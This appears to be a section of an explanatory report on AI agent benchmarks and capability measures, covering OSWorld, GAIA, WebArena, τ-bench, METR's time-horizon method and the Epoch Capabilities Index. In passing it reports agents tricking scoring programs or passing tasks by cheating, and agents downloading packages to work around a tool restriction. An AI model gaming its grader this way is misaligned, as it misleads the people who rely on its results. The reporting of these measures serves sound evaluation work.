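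Each question has one short answer, which a program compares with the correct answer. People answered 92% correctly, taking about 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the most complex. GPT-4 with plugins, which gave it access to tools, answered 15% correctly and none at the hardest level. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions and kept those to the other 300 secret for a public leaderboard.

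### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a whole desktop. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with programs such as the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice suite. In one task, a presentation is already open and the agent is told, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

The agent receives a screenshot, a text description of the items on the screen (called an accessibility tree), or both. It replies with a line of code that moves the mouse or presses keys, then receives an updated view. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches the step limit (15 in the original experiments). A script then checks the result, such as the saved file.

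Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. The best model, GPT-4 with the accessibility tree, completed 12.24%, and GPT-3.5 completed 2.69%. No model completed more than 6% with screenshots alone, partly because the models struggled to work out the exact coordinates to click.

### Scores since launch

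The table gives dated scores for each test, though not every one was a record.

| Date | WebArena | GAIA | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 14.4%, GPT-4 (July 2023) | 15%, GPT-4 with plugins (November 2023) | 12.2%, GPT-4 (April 2024) |
| October 2024 | – | 40.5%, Omne | 14.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Late 2025 | – | 74.5% (September) | 66.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Early 2026 | 74.3% | – | 72.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
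| August 2026 | – | – | 86.0%, Claude Fable 5; 90.2%, Intelligence-Indeed Agent |
| People | 78.2% | 92% | 72.4% |

The best-known figure for OSWorld comes from the AI Index, where Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) gives a rise "from roughly 12% to 66.3%". The rise appears under a heading about agents' progress in 2025, but it took more than a year and a half, since the 12% matches GPT-4's score from April 2024 and the 66.3% is Claude Opus 4.5's. Most of the gain came in the later part of that period. GReverse lists 14.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

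The two scores also come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI, a major update in July 2025, called OSWorld-Verified, changed most of the instructions and grading scripts, and the developers have since changed another 10% of the instructions. Many testers also skip eight tasks that need Google Drive, as XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows, leaving 361.

Step limits have grown too. GPT-4 had 15 steps in 2024, while Claude Fable 5 had up to 100 in August 2026. Stanford HAI does not give the step limit for the 66.3% result. About 12% of the tasks need more than 20 clicks, text entries or key presses, so an agent that takes one action per step could not finish them in 15 steps. But the median task needs only six actions, so a higher limit can explain only a small part of the rise. The effect of the July 2025 repairs is harder to judge without running an old model on the repaired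 tasks.

Scores kept rising in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the students' 72.36% in February, though it was tested on the revised tasks. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists the same model at 86.0% in August, based on a single run, and the Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%.

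The AI Index makes recent progress on GAIA look faster than it was. It shows accuracy rising from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% that September. But *Long Term Memory* (2024) had already reported 40.53% on the secret questions in October 2024 for Omne, which combined GPT-4o with o1-preview. By January 2025, *Eliza* (2025) listed 49.33% for another agent, Langfun. The AI Index used a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University that runs its own tests, so the low starting point probably reflects which agents had been tested there. The best score rose by roughly 25 points from January to September 2025, rather than 55.

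On WebArena, the AI Index puts the best agent at 74.3% in early 2026, within four points of the human score. That human score, which comes from students who failed 22% of the tasks, is probably too low. When Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to their own students, the success rate was 88%. Zhou and colleagues attribute half of the original students' failures to misread instructions and incomplete work, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time. In the other half, the students strayed further from the task. *WebATLAS* (2025) instead treats the failures as evidence that many WebArena tasks are impossible.

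### Why agent scores are less stable

Unlike a mathematics problem, a question about a website may have a different answer from one year to the next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that GAIA agents search the live web and build each step on the last, so the same agent can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. About 10% of OSWorld tasks also depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend on TripAdvisor. The grading script looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible to pass. WebArena avoids this problem by using its own copies of websites.

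Scores also depend on the scaffold and the budget, so a comparison that leaves out the scaffold could rank models in the wrong order. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the Princeton leaderboard, tested 14 models with two scaffolds on GAIA's public questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% with one scaffold, at a cost of $1,686. It scored 64.8% for $666 with the other scaffold and a high reasoning setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, scored 64.2% with that second scaffold for $122, one question fewer out of 165. The smaller model o4-mini scored 58.2% on its low reasoning setting with the second scaffold, compared with 55.8% on its high setting with the first.

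Graders can also be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) addressed the design of agent benchmarks in general. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found serious errors in about 10% of that benchmark's tasks. One reviewer went through every task, and the other checked a random sample. Some grading scripts rejected correct work. One task asks for cars to hire from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but its script also requires pick-up and return at noon, which the instruction does not mention. Other scripts accepted bad work. In one task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, and the script checks only that the agent has zoomed out, so shrinking the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass.

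If all these errors caused correct work to be marked as failed, the highest legitimate score would be about 90%, which the Intelligence-Indeed Agent has reached. The limit could be higher, because some errors make tasks easier and the developers may have fixed others since the review. Either way, OSWorld has little room left to separate the best agents.

Epoch AI also questioned which skill the scores measure. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with short programs. For example, an agent can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the values above them by writing a few lines of Python instead of using the spreadsheet program. Better coding could therefore raise an OSWorld score without any improvement in using a mouse. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a category for models without a separate tool for running code, but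 this may not remove the effect entirely, because Epoch AI saw agents without such a tool download Python packages anyway.

### Longer tasks: OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026 the original OSWorld tasks were too short to be a good test of office work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. That is around 50 times as long as the median task in the original test.

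Each task has many checkpoints, and agents receive two scores. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, with some checkpoints counting more than others. The strict score is the share of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7%. Sai, an agent from the company Simular AI, has scores of 73.0% and 28.25%. The gap matters because a user may have to find and fix whatever the agent left undone.

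Strict scores fall towards zero on the longest tasks, even where partial scores stay high. *OSWorld 2.0* also found that agents often fail at tasks people find easy. METR measures the difficulty of its software tasks by how long they take people, so trends on those tasks apply only partly to computer use.

Speed has improved along with accuracy. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores, and they are not a reliable basis for ranking GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1, because OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work offline, while Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading. The official settings also vary, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* ranks results separately for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

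### Repeated success: τ-bench

A customer-service agent has to get the same kind of request right every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this with two simulated service desks, one for a shop (115 tasks) and one for an airline (50 tasks). GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. The agent has a written company policy and tools to read and change a database.

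In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds only if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and tells her both figures, $54.04 and $41.64. This grading is quick and objective, but an agent that does nothing can pass some tasks. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged, and the task doesn't require the agent to give any information.

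Yao and colleagues ran each task several times and introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks, with C(n, k) as in the formula for pass@k. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 54% (15/28), a pass^4 of 21% (15/70) and a pass^8 of zero.

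GPT-4o, the best model in the study, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on a single try. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%, although the task and the database were the same each time and only the conversation varied.

This could not be seen from the average alone. An agent that always solves the same 61.2% of tasks and never solves the others has a pass^8 of 61.2%. An agent with a 61.2% chance of solving each task has the same average, but its pass^8 is 0.612⁸, or about 2%. A company could safely give the first agent the kinds of request it always handles well, while the second would be unreliable on all of them. GPT-4o was between these two extremes.

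WebArena provides similar evidence from tasks that differ only in their details. Zhou and colleagues wrote most of their tasks in groups that share a template. One group, for example, includes copying one software project and copying every project that belongs to a company. Of the 61 templates on which a GPT model succeeded at least once, GPT-4 completed every version of only four.

Agents failed partly because they did not reliably use the rules they had. When Yao and colleagues removed the shop's policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes probably came from common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are less intuitive, removing the policy cut its score from 33.2% to 10.8%.

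Many published results still give little information about consistency. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on a GAIA agent, names the more lenient pass@k as its main measure, although most of its results are for single attempts. For τ-bench, the AI Index gives only single-attempt scores, led by Claude Opus 4.5 with 70.2% in early 2026. By the same reasoning as for GPT-4o, that score is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 6% to 70%. It is also hard to compare with GPT-4o's scores because the benchmark has changed. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.

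## Length of task completed: METR's time horizon

A model's success rate depends on the set of tasks used to test it, and researchers keep replacing these sets as they become too easy. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure and estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the estimated doubling time was 3.6 months, and the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

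### Timing people on the tasks

Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all. The 66 shortest take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and METR used them to measure models too weak to act as agents. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take from a minute to around 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

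| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

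METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how METR recruits and pays them. Most come through the professional networks of METR's staff. They need a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a qualifying task. They earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else who tries the task.

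A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The original study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

### From test runs to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a new model. Staff first choose a scaffold and adjust it on a separate set of practice tasks. The agent then attempts each test task six times, within limits on time and tokens, and a program scores every attempt. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Several people check the flagged runs and correct the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

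METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person, in minutes, the curve is

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

The number a reflects the model's ability, and b is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The fitting procedure finds the a and b that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, such as a series of crossword puzzles of different sizes, because a model that can do one can often do the others. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is the t at which a = b × log₂(t), or 2^(a/b) minutes.

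GPT-5 makes a convenient example. METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to a comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points are enough to recover the curve. Log-odds are 0 at 137 minutes and ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, at 25 minutes. Getting from 137 minutes to 25 means halving the length 2.45 times, so b is 1.39/2.45, or 0.565. Then a is 0.565 × log₂(137), or 4.01. The curve predicts these success rates for GPT-5:

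| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Success declines gradually with length. GPT-5 would fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks and still complete about a quarter of the eight-hour ones.

As on τ-bench, a 50% success rate could come from solving the same half of the tasks every time or from an even chance on each. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be only about 60% if each attempt succeeded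 independently with the probability given by the curve. Success therefore depends much more on the particular task than on luck, and the time a task takes people captures only part of what makes it hard.

### What the hours refer to

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. It is often taken to mean that an agent can work by itself for two hours, but METR does not use the agent's own working time in the calculation. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, took hours to rebuild gotree, which would take an engineer weeks. An agent can also run for days without achieving much, which would not raise its horizon.

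METR does not count a collection of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another problem that can be understood only by knowing the earlier work.

A model's time horizon also depends on which people it is compared with. METR's contractors know the field but have never seen the project, so METR likens them to a new employee or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small number of METR's own software repairs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a repair that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. An experienced employee who takes a two-hour horizon to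 mean two hours of their own work will therefore expect far too much of the model.

Sydney Von Arx, who co-wrote the original paper, complained in an interview quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson that people are "reading too much into the graph".

### From 30 seconds to a working week

When ChatGPT came out, the top models could handle tasks that take people about 30 seconds, according to AI Directory. The table shows how the estimates rose after that. Version 1.0 is the set of 170 tasks from March 2025, and version 1.1 is the enlarged set that METR adopted in January 2026. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

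| Model | Date | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at ChatGPT's launch | November 2022 | About 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
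| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |

The first paper's seven-month doubling time was based on 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The oldest could do almost none of the tasks except the very short ones, so the trend might have been a result of combining those tasks with longer ones. Kwa and colleagues checked this by leaving out the short tasks and looking only at 2023 to 2025, and found a growth rate within 11% of the rate for the whole period. They also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' estimates of how long each repair would take. Horizons again grew exponentially, with an even shorter doubling time. They suspected that the developers had underestimated how long an outsider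 would need for the easier repairs, which would make the trend look too steep.

### Version 1.1 and the correction of March 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains how the new version changed the estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that an agent could pass by cheating. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software developed by the UK AI Security Institute.

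METR's revised estimates were lower for older models and higher for newer ones. The estimated horizon fell 35% for the first version of GPT-4 and 57% for the November 2023 version, and rose 55% for GPT-5. The models themselves had not changed, so the revisions show how much a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. A revision that halves a model's horizon is as large as the frontier's progress over one doubling time.

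The new software explains little of the change. METR ran three models on the new tasks in both the old system and Inspect, and the results were almost the same. For example, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in one and 119 in the other. Most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

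Lower estimates for 2023 and higher ones for 2025 make the line between them steeper. The doubling time depends even more on the starting year:

| Period | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two estimates since 2019 agree so closely partly because both trend lines start with the same old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The press sometimes gives METR's doubling time as seven months, which is the trend since 2019, and sometimes as four months, which is roughly the trend since 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to testing statistically whether the pace really changed in 2024.

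METR made another revision on 3 March 2026, correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages a fitting procedure from choosing extreme values for numbers such as a and b. Regularisation has more influence where data are scarce, so such a mistake would matter most for the strongest models, which fail few of the tasks. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

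### The ceiling

To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. It began to run out of long enough tasks in 2026. Most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the longest take around 30 hours.

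Near the top of the task range, a few results can change the estimate a lot. A model with a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have a horizon of 26 hours if it solved six of ten 16-hour tasks, and 45 hours if it solved seven.

Under version 1.0, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate. Version 1.1 added more long tasks, which reduced that to 2.3 times. Within weeks, however, Claude Opus 4.6 had an upper limit of 66 hours, more than five times its estimate. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a lower bound, because true horizons of 20 and 40 hours would have produced similar results.

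The chart then did not change for half a year. In August it still had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, but another measurement with the same tasks would have added little information.

### Longer tasks: the update of November 2026

METR released a new version, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence about the abilities that would speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that TH2 includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original set, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse.

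The exponential trend continued on the tasks with checkable results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time means tenfold growth in a year.

The new figure fits the older ones reasonably well. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is almost 700 times the 3.5 minutes that version 1.1 gives for the first GPT-4. That is 9.4 doublings in the 42 months between the two releases, or one every four and a half months, close to the 131 days (4.3 months) that METR had found for the period since 2023. The comparison uses two different sets of tasks, and version 1.1 showed that changing the tasks can change a horizon by half. An error of that size would add or remove about one of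 the nine doublings.

The harder problem is measuring how long the new tasks take people. METR usually gets about four people to attempt each task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost between $8,000 and $16,000 in basic pay, and some would probably fail. A set with many such tasks therefore has to rely largely on estimated lengths, and errors in those estimates directly affect the calculated time horizon.

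### Few human timings

Nguyen and Fithian report that version 1.1 already used an expert's estimate of task length for 29% of its 228 tasks, because METR lacked usable human timings for them. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so recent models' horizons rest mainly on estimates of how long people would take.

Even the measured times could be biased in either direction. METR thinks they are probably longer than professionals would take in their usual work, because the contractors lack background knowledge of the project. But the bonus for speed shortens the times, and so does leaving out failed attempts, because the people who would have taken longest often give up. In one group of attempts in the original study, 286 of 558 succeeded.

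If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. For example, if the estimates for the longest tasks are too high and the measured times for short ones are right, recent models look better than they are and the trend is too steep.

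*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

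The growth rate is much better established than any single model's horizon. A model's estimated horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but if horizons double every four months, that error is equivalent to dating the model four months too early or too late.

### Unrealistic tasks

METR's tasks come with full instructions and an automatic test of success, and few jobs consist of such work. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Time horizons in other fields can be much longer or shorter.

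Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task, whether resources are limited, and whether the problem is new. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But their success improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, and the messier half showed no sign of a plateau. METR later found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

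These results suggest that messy work mostly lowers the horizon by some factor without changing its growth rate. If so, models reach a given ability later on real work than on METR's tasks. A model whose horizon on real work is a tenth of METR's figure is 3.3 doublings behind, or 23 months at the original seven-month doubling time and 12 months at the current one. But the evidence is limited. All 170 tasks were tidy enough for a program to score, so even the messier half leaves out most of what makes office work messy. Kwa and colleagues designed their checks to find large differences in the trend, and did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

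Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's performance on real work is falling behind METR's trend. At 80% success, he puts the horizon implied by the trend at 33 times the one OpenAI reports for its own internal research work, and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts, so the lag would be growing. But the METR horizons in these comparisons are extrapolations, converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, and four months is a short period for judging a growth rate. His figures are stronger evidence against applying such extrapolations to everyday research than against METR's measurements.

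### Fifty per cent as a standard

According to an argument posted on the page of *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the success rate an agent needs depends on how it is used. A 50% success rate is very useful to a researcher who checks every result, because they can keep the successes and discard the rest. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

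METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are about a fifth as long. It does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks would make the result unreliable. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but this is far from the task lengths at which METR tests agents, so the estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve.

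Over several years the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, and METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. The two can still grow at different rates from one release to the next. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose by about half, from 92 to 137 minutes in METR's original estimates, while the 80% horizon rose by only a quarter, from 20 to 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore reasonable for tracking progress but a poor guide to what a company can leave a model to do unsupervised, which for GPT-5 was 25-minute tasks at best.

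### Equal steps on the chart

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, so the distance from 3 to 30 minutes is the same as from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the first increase is much easier for a model than the second.

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from which of the 26 models had solved it, then fitted a flexible line relating difficulty to length, without allowing longer tasks to be easier. The line rises steadily for very short tasks, is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and then rises steadily again. A model that can do most 3-minute tasks in the set can therefore do many of the 30-minute ones, and a small improvement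 can move its time horizon from 2 to 30 minutes.

A more flexible line will always fit the existing data at least as well as a straight one, so they also tested its predictions on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the line on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their two versions of the method did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave nearly the same results.

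Because of the flat stretch, the rise from GPT-4's few minutes to about half an hour required less improvement than any later rise by the same factor, although it looks like a large advance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they found that METR's published horizons follow the models' estimated ability almost perfectly once ability is put on a suitable scale. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

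Their finding matters more for future measurements, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours, the limit of the tasks they studied. If tasks of 50 and 150 hours turn out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons could triple with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises more steeply there, horizons could stall while models keep improving. TH2 extends into this range.

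### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The longest at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra gave a higher median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

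Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Within six weeks of the forecast, the time horizon had risen halfway to the forecast's median on a logarithmic scale. On 5 March Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt "much too conservative", but cautioned against taking the 12 hours literally. Mythos Preview passed the lower end of the forecast range in May. In November, METR used its new tasks to estimate GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week, which was the upper end of the range.

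| Date | Longest horizon | Compared with the forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | About 5 hours, Claude Opus 4.5 | Starting point |
| February 2026 | About 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | Half the median |
| May 2026 | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview | Above the 20th percentile |
| November 2026 | About 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra (TH2) | About the 80th percentile |

The forecast was too low, but less so than Cotra feared in March, since a result at or above the 80th percentile should occur about one time in five. Because the tasks changed, the forecast can't be judged exactly.

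In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length in the spring of 2027.

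## Many benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by combining existing scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. METR, by contrast, measured time horizons with its own tasks and had to replace them when they became too easy for newer models. On the ECI, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026.

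### How the index links different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Epoch AI compares it to chess, where both players and puzzles can have Elo ratings. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function turns log-odds into a score, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models quickly go from failing most of them to passing most. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler slope.

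Suppose there are three models and two tests, and only model B has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | – | 73% |

For now, let both slopes be 1, and let the easy test's difficulty be the zero of the scale. A scored 50% on that test, so its capability is 0. The log-odds of 88% are about 2, so B's capability is 2. B's log-odds on the hard test are −1, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's capability, at 3. C's log-odds on the hard test are +1, which puts C at 4. C is therefore four units ahead of A, although they have no test in common. The equation also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for A on the hard test and 98% for C on the easy one.

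Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and no set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits them all exactly. Their program adjusts these values together to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on extreme values. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they would have had only weak links to the rest.

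### Why old scores change

The equation uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. So would halving them all and doubling the slopes. Somebody therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues based both on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Epoch AI instead sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and C in the example were those two models, each unit would equal five points and B would score 140.

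Even with two models' scores fixed, a small difference on a nearly saturated test can move another model's score. Suppose C now takes the easy test and gets 95%, three percentage points less than the equation predicted. The log-odds of 95% are about 3, so C's capability is 3 rather than 4. B and C are now only one unit apart, but their log-odds on the hard test still differ by two, so the hard test's slope must be 2. With A still at 130 and C at 150, B rises from 140 to about 143, though it has taken no new test.

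Scores in the real index move for the same reason. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, with 153.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. Llama 3-70B, a model from 2024, rose from 119.1 to 122.6. All these changes are within the published intervals, so a lead of a point or two between models means little.

### The record since GPT-3.5

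The table shows models that held the record when they came out. GPT-3.5's score comes from the older fit, because the standard index leaves out models released before 2023. The scores from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 come from the September 2026 fit, with 90% confidence intervals. The last two scores in the table come from the 11 November issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

| Date | Model | Score | Interval |
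|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
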